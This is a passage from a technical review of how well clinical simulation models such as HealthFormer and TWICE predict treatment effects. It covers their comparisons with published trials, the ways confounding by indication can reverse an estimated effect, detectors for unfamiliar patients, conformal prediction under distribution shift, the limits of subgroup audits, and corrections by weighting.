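In April 2026, Lutsker and colleagues compared HealthFormer's simulations with 41 published trial results. The model was trained on data from about 15,000 volunteers in the Human Phenotype Project, an Israeli cohort with unusually detailed measurements, including body scans, sleep recordings, continuous glucose readings and gut bacteria. Only 4,390 of them had any medication entries.

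The team first tested the model on other datasets without retraining it. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.52 for 74 measurements in UK Biobank and 0.39 for 37 measurements in NHANES, a health survey of the American population. Correlations of this size account for about 27% and 15% of the variation between people. The task was also fairly easy, since the model predicted each measurement from others taken at the same visit and did not have to predict future values or the effects of a treatment.

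Before the test, the team matched the outside measurements to HealthFormer's own cohort by rank. A participant whose blood pressure was higher than that of 90% of UK Biobank received the code for the 90th percentile of HealthFormer's cohort. If everyone in UK Biobank had blood pressure 10 points higher than the Israeli volunteers, this step would remove the difference. The test therefore can't show whether the model would predict absolute levels correctly in a new population, and the matching requires data from that population in advance.

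HealthFormer's disease forecasts in UK Biobank are also only a partial test of transfer, because they relied on a second model trained on UK Biobank's own outcomes. HealthFormer summarised each participant's measurements, and the second model predicted disease from those summaries. For chronic kidney disease, this gave a C-index of 0.834, compared with 0.833 when the second model used ordinary measurements directly.

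### The 41 trial comparisons

For each trial, Lutsker and colleagues generated 200 artificial patients from the published table of baseline characteristics. They drew each characteristic from a bell curve with the published average and spread, then added entries for the drug or exercise programme. The predicted direction of the effect was right in all 41 comparisons, and 30 predictions fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Some were very close, such as a predicted 7.9% fall in blood pressure with amlodipine, compared with 7.5% in the trial.

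The model got the direction of the effect right in all 41 comparisons, but the treatment improved the measurement in every one, so a model that had learned only that treated people improve would have scored the same. The team has some evidence against this explanation, because in its simulations the gout drug allopurinol lowered uric acid but did not change haemoglobin, while iron supplements changed haemoglobin but not uric acid. However, the team also counts it as a success that statins left HbA1c unchanged, even though its methods section cites published evidence that statins raise it.

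Some of the 11 predictions outside the trial's interval had large errors. The table lists the six misses on main outcomes and one of the five on secondary outcomes (empagliflozin).

| Treatment | Measurement | Predicted fall | Fall in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| Atorvastatin | LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% |
| Semaglutide | HbA1c | 11.4% | 19.3% |
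| Semaglutide, high dose | Body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Losartan | Systolic blood pressure | 15.0% | 17.4% |
| Ramipril | Systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin | Systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

A doctor using these figures to choose between drugs would often choose the wrong one. The model predicted that the two statins would be equally strong, but rosuvastatin lowered cholesterol by 9 points more in the trial. The model also predicted barely more weight loss for high-dose semaglutide than the 7.5% for liraglutide, an older drug.

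Lutsker and colleagues blame the training cohort for most of the underestimates. Few of its volunteers had changes as large as those in trials, so the predictions shrink towards the modest changes that dominate the data. HealthFormer's statin entries also don't distinguish moderate from intensive treatment, and few volunteers had taken semaglutide. If this explanation is right, then with other treatments too, people who respond strongly and are rare in the training cohort will get the predicted response of a typical volunteer.

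The predictions for ramipril and empagliflozin were too high, which the same explanation can't account for. For empagliflozin and similar diabetes drugs, the team suggests that observational data make the drug's effect look larger than it is. Someone who starts the drug may also lose weight, eat better or take other medicines, and the model can't reliably separate these causes. For ramipril, the artificial patients may not have matched those in the trial. The HOPE trial recruited people at high risk of heart disease whether or not they had high blood pressure, but HealthFormer's artificial patients for blood pressure trials came from a template for people with hypertension.

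The published figures are also a weaker check than they appear, because they are changes since the start of the trial, whereas HealthFormer's are differences from a simulated control group. The LIFE trial compared losartan with atenolol, another blood pressure drug, so its 17.4% is the fall among people taking losartan, not the difference between losartan and no treatment. Blood pressure that is high at enrolment tends to be lower later even without treatment, so a perfect simulation of losartan's effect should have come out below 17.4%, as HealthFormer's did. Comparing against changes since the start of a trial loses the protection of randomisation, which was the reason for using trials.

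The share of predictions that fall inside the interval is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because wide intervals are easier to hit. HealthFormer predicted a 15.0% fall in blood pressure for empagliflozin combined with losartan. The published estimate was 10.8%, but the prediction counted as a success because the interval extended to 15.1%.

### What artificial patients leave out

A trial's baseline table gives the average age and weight of the participants, but not whether the older ones were also lighter. It also omits nearly all of the 667 kinds of measurement that HealthFormer can take as inputs. Lutsker and colleagues argue that some of the artificial patients had combinations of characteristics that were rare or absent in the training cohort, which would make the comparisons a test of extrapolation. This is partly right, because the model did have to make predictions for unfamiliar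 combinations. However, its predictions only had to match one average per trial, so errors for different patients could cancel out.

The team also chose comparisons that HealthFormer had some chance of getting right. Each treatment needed at least 30 entries in the training data, and the team left out measurements that the model predicted poorly in its own cohort. These rules are sensible for a first test, and the team says it set them in advance. But the 73% success rate applies to common treatments and predictable measurements, and may be lower for a rarely used drug.

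The team had data on real participants for one trial, PNP3, which tested personalised diets over six months. HealthFormer predicted how 200 participants' measurements would change. For the six measurements available for nearly everyone, correlations between predicted and observed changes ranged from 0.49 (HbA1c) to 0.78 (diastolic blood pressure).

To make these predictions, the model received six months of glucose readings and diet logs, along with results from clinic visits during the trial. When it received only the measurements taken at the start, which are all a doctor has when recommending a diet, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.39. Some of the remaining correlation would arise even if the diets did nothing, since people with an unusually high reading on the first day tend to have a lower one later. The participants were also hardly an unfamiliar population, because the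 same research group ran PNP3 and the training cohort, with the same recruitment criteria and glucose sensors.

### How a correct forecast gives the wrong treatment effect

Confounding by indication can reverse the apparent effect of a drug, even in a model that fits its data perfectly. Suppose 100 patients in intensive care have the same low blood pressure on their charts. Fifty are recovering and fifty are getting worse. Their doctors can see this at the bedside, but it isn't in the records. Without a vasopressor, 80% of the recovering patients and 20% of the worsening ones would reach a safe blood pressure within an hour. The drug raises each patient's chance by 20 percentage points.

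Doctors give the drug to 40 of the worsening patients and 5 of the recovering ones. Of these 45 treated patients, 21 (47%) reach a safe pressure, compared with 38 of the 55 untreated patients (69%). The treated patients do 22 percentage points worse even though the drug helps everyone who receives it. A model trained on these records would learn that difference. In a trial that assigned the drug by chance, 70% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would reach a safe pressure.

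The size of this error depends on how local doctors prescribe the drug, which makes it especially troublesome in a new population. At a second hospital, doctors might give the drug to half of the patients in each group, and the records would then show its true benefit of 20 points. A simulation trained at the first hospital would be wrong by 42 points at the second, although the patients and the drug are the same at both hospitals.

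### TWICE and three kinds of control

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported tests designed to expose this error in TWICE, their model of intensive care. They had already found that its forecasts were less accurate at other hospitals. Over the 17 prediction tasks they could score at every site, its mean AUROC was 0.830 at the model's own hospitals, 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in 133 American hospitals from the eICU database. The best conventional model scored 0.829, 0.741 and 0.734. Since both models got worse, much of the loss probably comes from differences between the databases. MIMIC-IV and eICU lack some of the inputs that the models had used.

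The treatment tests used only patients from TWICE's own health system. In each scenario, the team selected patients at a point when doctors would normally choose a treatment, such as after a high potassium result. They wrote an order into the record and compared the simulated futures with those of a control group. In the drug tests, the control group could not receive any of the drugs being tested.

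Side effects served as positive controls. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so the choice of patients should distort estimates of side effects less than estimates of the intended effect. TWICE reproduced all four side effects the team specified in advance. In patients with high potassium, an insulin order raised the chance of low blood glucose within six hours by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs raised it by at most 0.6. Dexamethasone raised the chance of high glucose by 10.9 points. Propofol raised the chance of low blood pressure by 2.2 points, but two other sedatives raised it as much, so this result is weak evidence of an effect specific to propofol.

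The second kind of control was a drug, pantoprazole, that protects against stomach ulcers but should not change potassium, glucose or blood pressure within hours. Doctors give it to very ill patients, so a model that treated every order as a sign of illness would predict worse outcomes after it. In TWICE, pantoprazole changed these short-term outcomes by at most 0.6 points. Together, the two results show that the model had learned something about the drugs themselves.

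The opposite-treatment controls went badly. The team wrote in a treatment that should make the patient's problem worse, and in all four scenarios it failed to do so:

| Problem | Recommended treatment | Opposite treatment | Result in TWICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Potassium chloride | Chance of a lower potassium rose by 1.8 points with insulin and 1.3 with potassium chloride |
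| Low glucose | Dextrose | Insulin | Both improved glucose by about as much |
| Low oxygen on a ventilator | More oxygen | Less oxygen | Both improved oxygen levels by about as much |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Nicardipine | Norepinephrine lowered the chance of a safe pressure by 1.4 points, and nicardipine did not make the pressure worse |

Giving potassium to a patient who already has too much can be fatal, but there is a sensible reason why the records show potassium chloride orders between a high potassium result and a lower one. Red blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and release potassium, which makes the first result falsely high. A doctor who recognises this may order potassium chloride because the patient's true level is low, and the next test will show a lower value. The records don't include the doctor's reasoning.

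The way the team counted outcomes also contributed. The team could score glucose only in simulated futures that included another glucose test within the hour, and a dextrose order raised the share of such futures from 35% to 48%. An order can therefore seem to change a patient's glucose just by changing which futures include a test. This can't explain the oxygen result, because nearly all of the futures in the oxygen simulations included another oxygen reading.

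Lyu and colleagues then looked at patients who had actually received one of the treatments. Adding the treatment to the record should have improved the forecast of what happened next, but it never clearly did so in 26 combinations of treatment and outcome, and in one it made the forecast worse. Conventional methods did no better on the intended effects. One of them estimated that norepinephrine lowered the chance of a safe blood pressure by 14.7 percentage points, ten times the error in TWICE. A weighting method could use only 113 stays in which either choice was plausible. A different type of model would probably not solve the problem, because the records lack the information doctors used to choose treatments.

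HealthFormer has not passed an equivalent of the opposite-treatment test, so its 41 correct directions don't show that it is free of this error. It may be less prone to the error, though, because cholesterol usually stays fairly stable for months without treatment, so a fall after someone starts a statin is probably due to the statin. In intensive care, values change by the hour whatever the doctors do, and doctors respond to signs that aren't recorded.

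### TWICE's trial emulations and subgroup results

Two further tests copied the entry criteria of real trials. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days among ventilated patients with COVID-19, with a rate ratio of 0.64 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). TWICE gave a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04) for death in hospital, so it missed nearly all the benefit. The comparison is rough because it includes 32 patients and uses a different measure of death, and because the model did not receive COVID-19 test results.

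The other trial, ROSE, found that early use of a muscle-paralysing drug did not change deaths in severe lung failure. TWICE estimated a change of 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be zero and so is consistent with the trial. But no drug in either emulation changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points, so the model's results would have matched almost any trial that found no effect. The result also depended on how long the simulated futures could run. When the limit was one eighth as long, the drug appeared to increase deaths by 14.3 points, an error caused by leaving out unfinished futures.

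An appendix breaks down TWICE's forecasts by patient group. The mean AUROC was 0.834 for white patients, 0.846 for Black patients, 0.849 for Asian patients and 0.850 for Hispanic patients. TWICE did not do clearly worse than the best conventional model in any of the 14 groups. That is mildly encouraging for patients from minorities at these hospitals, but the numbers are small. There were 276 stays by Asian patients, and for at least one task the event occurred in only one of them. The appendix covers only how well TWICE ranked patients by risk, not its calibration in each group, and the team didn't report the drug tests by group. The appendix therefore can't show whether errors in simulated treatments are the same size across groups.

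### One trial's results with another trial's patients

RCT-Twin-GAN starts from trial data, which avoids confounding by indication within the original trial. Thangaraj, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Digital Twin Strategy*, designed it to generate an artificial version of one trial with the patient mix of another. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial patients while a second learns to tell them from real ones. It has the same aim as the transport formula, but it learns the relations between characteristics and outcomes instead of averaging over stated groups.

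*A novel digital twin-based approach to translate RCT findings to different populations*, the European Society of Cardiology's summary of a conference talk, describes research using two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. In SPRINT, the treatment had a clear benefit, with a hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events of 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89). In ACCORD, the hazard ratio was 0.88 (0.73 to 1.06), which was not statistically significant. The researchers generated a version of each trial using the characteristics on which the two trials' patients differed most.

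The journal version, *A novel digital twin strategy* (2026), reports that SPRINT with ACCORD's patients kept its significant benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.72 to 0.86), and that ACCORD with SPRINT's patients stayed at 0.87 (0.68 to 1.13). If patient mix explained the disagreement between the trials, SPRINT with ACCORD's patients should have looked like ACCORD. On this reading, each artificial trial takes its outcomes from the trial it is named after, and the patient mix explains little.

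However, in a 2024 conference abstract, the team attached the same figures to the opposite trials. In that version, SPRINT's benefit disappears once it has ACCORD's patients, which would mean that patient mix explains nearly all of the difference between the trials' results. The first reading has better support because the preprint and the journal version agree. But the team presents the method as a way to translate effects between populations, which fits the abstract's version better. Because it is unclear which figures belong to which trial, the study is not good evidence for either conclusion.

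Both readings warrant caution for two reasons. First, everyone in ACCORD had type 2 diabetes, while SPRINT excluded people with diabetes. If diabetes changes how well intensive treatment works, nobody could detect this from SPRINT's data, and matching the two trials on other characteristics would not help. Second, the true effect may not differ between the trials. If it were the same in both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so an artificial trial that reproduced the difference might be reproducing noise.

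### Patients too ill for the trial

A trial can confirm a simulation only for the kinds of people who took part. *Emulating real-world GLP-1 efficacy in type 2 diabetes through causal learning* questions whether effects measured in trials hold for ordinary patients. One response is to emulate the trial in health records by comparing patients who received different treatments and adjusting for other differences between them.

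In a 2025 paper, Orcutt and colleagues used TrialTranslator to compare 11 major trials of cancer drugs with American health records from the company Flatiron Health. They sorted the patients in those records, who had advanced cancer, by predicted risk of death. Patients at low and medium risk lived about as long as the trial participants and gained about as much from treatment. Patients at high risk died sooner and gained less.

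The drug may work equally well in these patients even if they gain less survival time. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by 30% in everyone, and that death rates stay constant over time. Patients who would otherwise have a median survival of 20 months gain 8.6 months, while those who would have 5 months gain 2.1. But the 2.1 months matter most to a patient in the second group who is deciding whether to accept the drug's side effects, and the trial's average gain would overstate the benefit for that patient.

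Doctors may give the stronger treatment to the fitter patients within a risk group, for reasons the records omit, which would bias the estimates. The agreement with trials suggests that the adjustment dealt with most of this bias at low and medium risk. The high-risk estimate is the hardest to check because high-risk patients seldom enter trials, so there is little randomised evidence to compare it with.

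## Methods for detecting patients the training data do not cover

A simulation will produce a treatment effect even for a patient too ill to have entered any trial, and the estimate looks the same as one for a patient the training data cover. Software could check how far the patient's record is from the training data and attach a warning if it is far. Most methods for this check need no outcomes from the new population, so a hospital could run them before relying on a simulation.

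### Scoring unfamiliar records

One method, drawn from Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, trains a classifier to tell which of two datasets a record came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two populations. The method needs records from both populations and a new classifier for every hospital.

The classifier can also detect differences that don't affect the simulation's accuracy. If the new hospital uses a different code for the same blood test, the classifier could identify its patients perfectly even though the simulation works well for them. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A classifier and two other standard tests detected a change in all eight. But the share of cases in which the model's set of likely answers included the right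 one fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and 77 in another, and the size of the detected change was almost unrelated to the size of the fall. Medical data could easily behave the same way.

One way to focus on differences that affect a model's predictions is to compare the predictions themselves. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that predicts death in hospital, using 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The test raised an alarm when the distribution of predicted risks differed between new patients and the original ones. It flagged patients under 65, patients from nursing homes and a change in how often one hospital ordered a blood test for heart failure. After the last change, the model's AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. The test raised no alarm for the pandemic as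 a whole, although a two-week window detected the first wave in April 2020. An alarm applies to a group and doesn't identify which patients have unreliable predictions.

Distance measures score one patient at a time. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average record, allowing for correlations between measurements. A weight of 95 kg and a height of 150 cm are each unremarkable, but a patient with both is far from the average. The calculation needs only the averages and correlations from the training cohort. But the distance counts every measurement, so in a model with hundreds of inputs, unimportant differences can hide an important one.

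An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. These numbers can't hold every detail, so the network relies on patterns in its training data, such as the link between creatinine and kidney function. It tends to make larger errors when rebuilding records that break those patterns, and the size of the error serves as the unfamiliarity score. A developer can train the network once and send it to other hospitals without sharing any patient records. However, the network may rebuild some unfamiliar records well, and the score won't flag those patients.

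Researchers can also train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. If five models put a patient's risk of death between 9% and 11%, the training data probably cover similar patients, while a range of 5% to 40% suggests they do not. This method needs no extra data, but it fails when all the models make similar predictions for patients outside the training data. For an 85-year-old, the predictions of the three models of the stroke trial would differ, but ten copies of any one of them would all make the same prediction.

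In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà removed groups such as elective admissions or patients with epilepsy from intensive care training data, then checked whether the models were less certain about those patients. Newborns were the only group that could be detected this way. When the team multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most of the models became more certain of their predictions.

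*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on newer versions of the same kind of data. The table gives the AUROC of three of them for separating unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. The distance and confidence scores come from the same type of neural network.

| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Model's own confidence |
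|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.636 |
| eICU, white | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.471 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.195 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.539 |

The autoencoder and the distance measure detected patients from a different database very well, but were nearly useless for detecting those from a different age or ethnic group. The score of 0.195 means the model usually assigned higher confidence to patients from the other database than to patients from its own.

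A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that predictions for these patients were wrong, since younger patients' records may look much like older patients', and the model may work well for both. But the detectors also missed obvious errors. When the team multiplied one measurement in each record by ten, the autoencoder's AUROC was only about 0.8. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream detectors can fail for models of cancer survival, so simulations that predict when events happen may be even harder to monitor.

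### The Dutch heart-valve study

A detector is more useful if predictions are worse for the patients it flags. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026) on 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days.

The team held out each hospital in turn. They trained a simple model to predict death within 30 days on 80% of the patients at the other four hospitals and kept the remaining 20% for internal testing. An autoencoder then scored how unfamiliar each patient at the held-out hospital was. Patients counted as unfamiliar if they scored higher than 90% of the development patients.

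The team measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival). A hospital's Brier score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by group size. For example, if 80% of patients are in a group with a score of 0.025 and 20% are in a group with a score of 0.065, the hospital's score is 0.033, which matches neither group's score.

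The study found markedly higher error among unfamiliar patients than among familiar ones at all five hospitals. Ordinary external validation averaged the two groups together. When the team divided each hospital's patients into ten equal groups by unfamiliarity, error tended to rise with distance from the development data. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually and then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth.

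The team also weighted each held-out hospital's patients to resemble the development patients. If the model then did as well as in internal testing, its worse performance before weighting probably came from the hospital's different mix of patients.

| Hospital held out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Gap from internal testing, after weighting | Unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Shrank or disappeared | Substantial share |
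| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | No notable gap before weighting | Small share |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Shrank or disappeared | Small share |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Shrank or disappeared | Substantial share |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Remained | Substantial share |

Based on these results, Azizmalayeri and colleagues would use the model unchanged at Hospitals 2 and 3, with a detector to withhold predictions for the few unfamiliar patients. They would adapt the model before using it at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, because its predictions would otherwise be poor for too many patients.

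The team notes that the 90% threshold is a choice, because there is no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar patients. They tried only one simple type of autoencoder, and its scores depend on how good and how representative its training data are. They also note that weighting can't work if the new hospital has too few patients who resemble the development group, and they call for tests in other areas of medicine and in actual use.

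The Brier score is also hard to compare between groups, because it rises with the death rate even when the predicted risks are exactly right. If every patient in a group has a 3% risk and the model predicts 3%, the group's score is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. At a 10% risk it is 0.09. Unfamiliar patients may have been sicker, in which case some of the extra error was unavoidable. The AUC also differed between the two groups, which suggests a real loss of accuracy, but comparing predicted and observed deaths in each group would be a better test. Hospital 4 also had only about 78 deaths, or roughly eight in each tenth of its patients, so the jump in the last tenth could partly be chance.

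### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction attaches an interval to each prediction. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and researchers have blood pressure readings from 99 patients who were not in its training data. They calculate the model's error for each patient and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, they take the 90th error, say 14 points, and report every new prediction as plus or minus 14.

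If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. This guarantee holds for any model, because a poor model gets wider intervals.

The guarantee does not hold in a different population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why using two kinds of patient, one easier to predict than the other. Suppose the 14-point interval covers 95% of patients under 65 and 70% of older patients. If 80% of the original patients are under 65, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a clinic where 30% are under 65, coverage falls to 77.5%.

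*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting the errors. Each patient's weight is the share of such patients in the new population divided by their share in the original one. In the example, patients under 65 get a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and older patients get 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The large errors of older patients then count for more, and the interval widens until it covers 90% of the clinic's patients. If the weights are unknown, researchers can estimate them with a classifier that distinguishes the two datasets.

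The team tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases from the original population and 82.2% after the team changed the mix of cases. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

Weighting reduces precision, as it did for the UK Biobank cohort. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. With 1,000 patients in the example, the effective sample size is about 390.

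The method also requires overlap between the original data and the new population, because a kind of patient absent from the original data would need an infinite weight. If a new patient's own weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% interval becomes unlimited, which reflects how little the data contain about such patients. Analysts may cap the weights to prevent this. Tibshirani and colleagues did so with one type of classifier because it sometimes assigned a case to one dataset with 100% probability.

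Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across patients. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that overall coverage met its target in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, but standard conformal methods fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 checks. Coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below target for groups with high genetic risk or severe disease. For demographic groups it was on target on average, although some of those fell short too. In one cohort, intervals with a 90% target covered 82.5% of visits by the most impaired patients.

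Calculating a separate interval for each group helps only if the group is large enough. With nine patients, even an interval based on the largest error gives only 90% coverage, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 patients. Zhong and colleagues restored coverage for nearly every high-risk group by pooling more data and calibrating by group, but the intervals for some of the sickest patients became more than twice as wide. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports similar widening with other methods that aim at fairness between groups.

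Separate intervals can still fail at a new hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths at 82 American hospitals and calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. This improved coverage across the pooled test hospitals. At individual hospitals, coverage improved less for all three models, and for one it got worse. Pooling hides such errors because a hospital with 85% coverage and another with 95% average out to 90%.

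### What records without outcomes cannot reveal

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in a new population before any outcomes are known. One reweights the original results, as in the blood pressure example. Another uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 90% of its original patients, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 for only 75% of patients at a new hospital, the estimated accuracy there is 75%.

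*Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that such estimates would be valuable to regulators because collecting labelled medical data is very expensive. But *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes the task as an open problem. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these methods commonly assume that the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes stays the same. They therefore assume that there is no concept shift, and no amount of data on characteristics could replace that assumption.

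Two clinics could have identical sets of patient records but different death rates. For example, a model might give each of the 1,000 patients at both clinics a 10% risk of death, but 100 die at the first and 200 at the second, perhaps because people at the second reach the clinic later in their illness and nobody records the delay. A classifier can't tell the clinics apart. Distances, autoencoder errors and disagreements between models are the same at both, because each is calculated from the record. The conformal weights all equal 1, so the intervals and the estimated accuracy don't change. Adding a million records per clinic would not help any of these methods detect the difference.

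Comparing predictions with actual outcomes can reveal the problem quickly. If the second clinic followed up 100 patients and 20 died, the 95% confidence interval for its death rate would be about 12% to 28%, which excludes the predicted 10%.

The Bangladeshi woman in London is in this position with Delphi-2M. The model does not take ethnicity as an input, and even a detector that did couldn't show whether her predicted risk was too high or too low.

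Hospital 5 in the Dutch study may be a real example. Its death rate was 2.8% after weighting, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, so patients with similar recorded characteristics seem to have died less often there. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that a difference in the relation between characteristics and outcomes could explain why the model's performance gap remained. But the evidence is weak, because a rate of 3.4% would have meant about 57 deaths at Hospital 5 instead of 45, and chance alone could produce that difference.

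### How precise a subgroup audit can be

Once outcomes are available, auditors can check the model in each group, but small groups give imprecise results. Suppose 40 people in a group have a heart attack and the model had flagged 32 of them as high risk. Its sensitivity, the share of these people it flagged, is 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 6.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%, and the model could be missing anywhere from about 8% to 32% of the group's heart attacks.

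Comparing two groups is even harder. If each group had 40 heart attacks and the model caught 80% in one and 65% in the other, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so an auditor would report no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 80% and 75%, the audit would need about 1,100 heart attacks in each group.

The number of events limits precision here, so the number of people can be misleading. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 events. If five in 1,000 people had a heart attack each year, it would take about 200 years to observe that many heart attacks among the 236 Bangladeshi participants in UK Biobank.

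Audits with far fewer patients are common enough to be a problem. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* included only four patients aged 40 or over in its test of a drug response model. None of the four responded to the drug, and the model predicted this with 100% accuracy. The paper rightly draws no conclusions about fairness from this result. Even a sample that meets a recommended minimum size can include very few patients from some groups. In an example from *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a minimum sample of 511 patients for a kidney injury model would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, most of whom would not have the injury.

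An audit that finds no gap is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that the same result can occur because no gap exists, because the auditors examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small for the test to find anything. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), some groups are so small that even the largest possible gap would not give a conclusive result.

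Auditors can calculate in advance how large a gap between groups they could detect. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for doing this when groups differ in size. Publishing the confidence interval for each group would also help, because a doctor can judge the evidence much better from "between 68% and 92%" than from "no significant difference".

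### The cost of withholding predictions

The obvious use for a detector is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. This makes sense when doctors would otherwise trust a wrong prediction, but the patients who lose their predictions are often from groups that the training data cover poorly.

Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from a well-represented group and 100 from a rare one, and its detector flags 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. If predictions are withheld for flagged patients, 45 patients in the first group and 40 in the second get none. The rare group is 10% of all patients but 47% of those without a prediction. The model's reported accuracy probably improves, because many of the difficult cases no longer count towards it.

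*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed confidence threshold also withholds predictions most often from the smallest groups, because small samples lower a model's confidence. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the data are strong enough to rule out every consistent answer for a group, so that a small sample alone would not be a reason to withhold one.

Patients who still receive predictions may not benefit either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that withholding uncertain predictions can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it can lower accuracy in the group that was already worst off. This happens when a model assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 patients in a group, and 30 of its 40 least confident predictions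 are correct. Withholding those 40 leaves 30 correct predictions out of 60, so accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

The poor results for age and ethnicity in *Unmasking the Chameleons* suggest that a detector can also miss under-represented patients whose records look ordinary. These patients would then receive predictions that may be wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but with an AUROC of 0.55 it would also withhold predictions from almost as large a share of other patients.

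A hospital could still show a flagged patient's doctor a prediction with a wide interval, or it could recommend a direct test, such as HbA1c for diabetes. Whether it is fair to withhold the model altogether depends on the care those patients would get without it. Either way, the hospital should follow up the patients it flags, because their outcomes are the data the model lacks.

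## Corrections that need no outcomes from the new population

Following up flagged patients takes months or years, and a hospital may want to use a simulation sooner. Developers can try to correct the model with the data they already have and, at most, a description of the new patients. Most of these methods weight some of the training data more heavily or change what the model learns from it, so they depend on how much information the data contain about the new patients.

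### Weighting

The simplest correction weights each patient by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training data, as conformal prediction does under covariate shift. Suppose a training cohort has 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and the target population is half A and half B. Patients in group A get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and those in group B get 0.5/0.05, or 10. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 190 unweighted ones.

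That figure applies to an average over both groups. For group B alone, the data still describe only 50 people. If one of them dies, the group's death rate is 2% with or without the weights. Weighting helps when a model has to compromise between groups, for example because it fits one line for how risk rises with age. The weights move that line from group A towards group B, so it fits group A less well. A model flexible enough to fit each group separately gains less from the weights. It may also memorise the 50 patients who count tenfold. *Contextures* (2025) cites evidence that weighting overfits easily and usually needs stronger limits on how closely the model follows its training data.

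Reweighting cannot correct for a group with no patients in the data, and even a dataset that looks diverse can be missing such groups. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* that a dataset may include elderly patients, Asian patients and women without including any elderly Asian women with a particular disease.

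### Changing the population the answer is about

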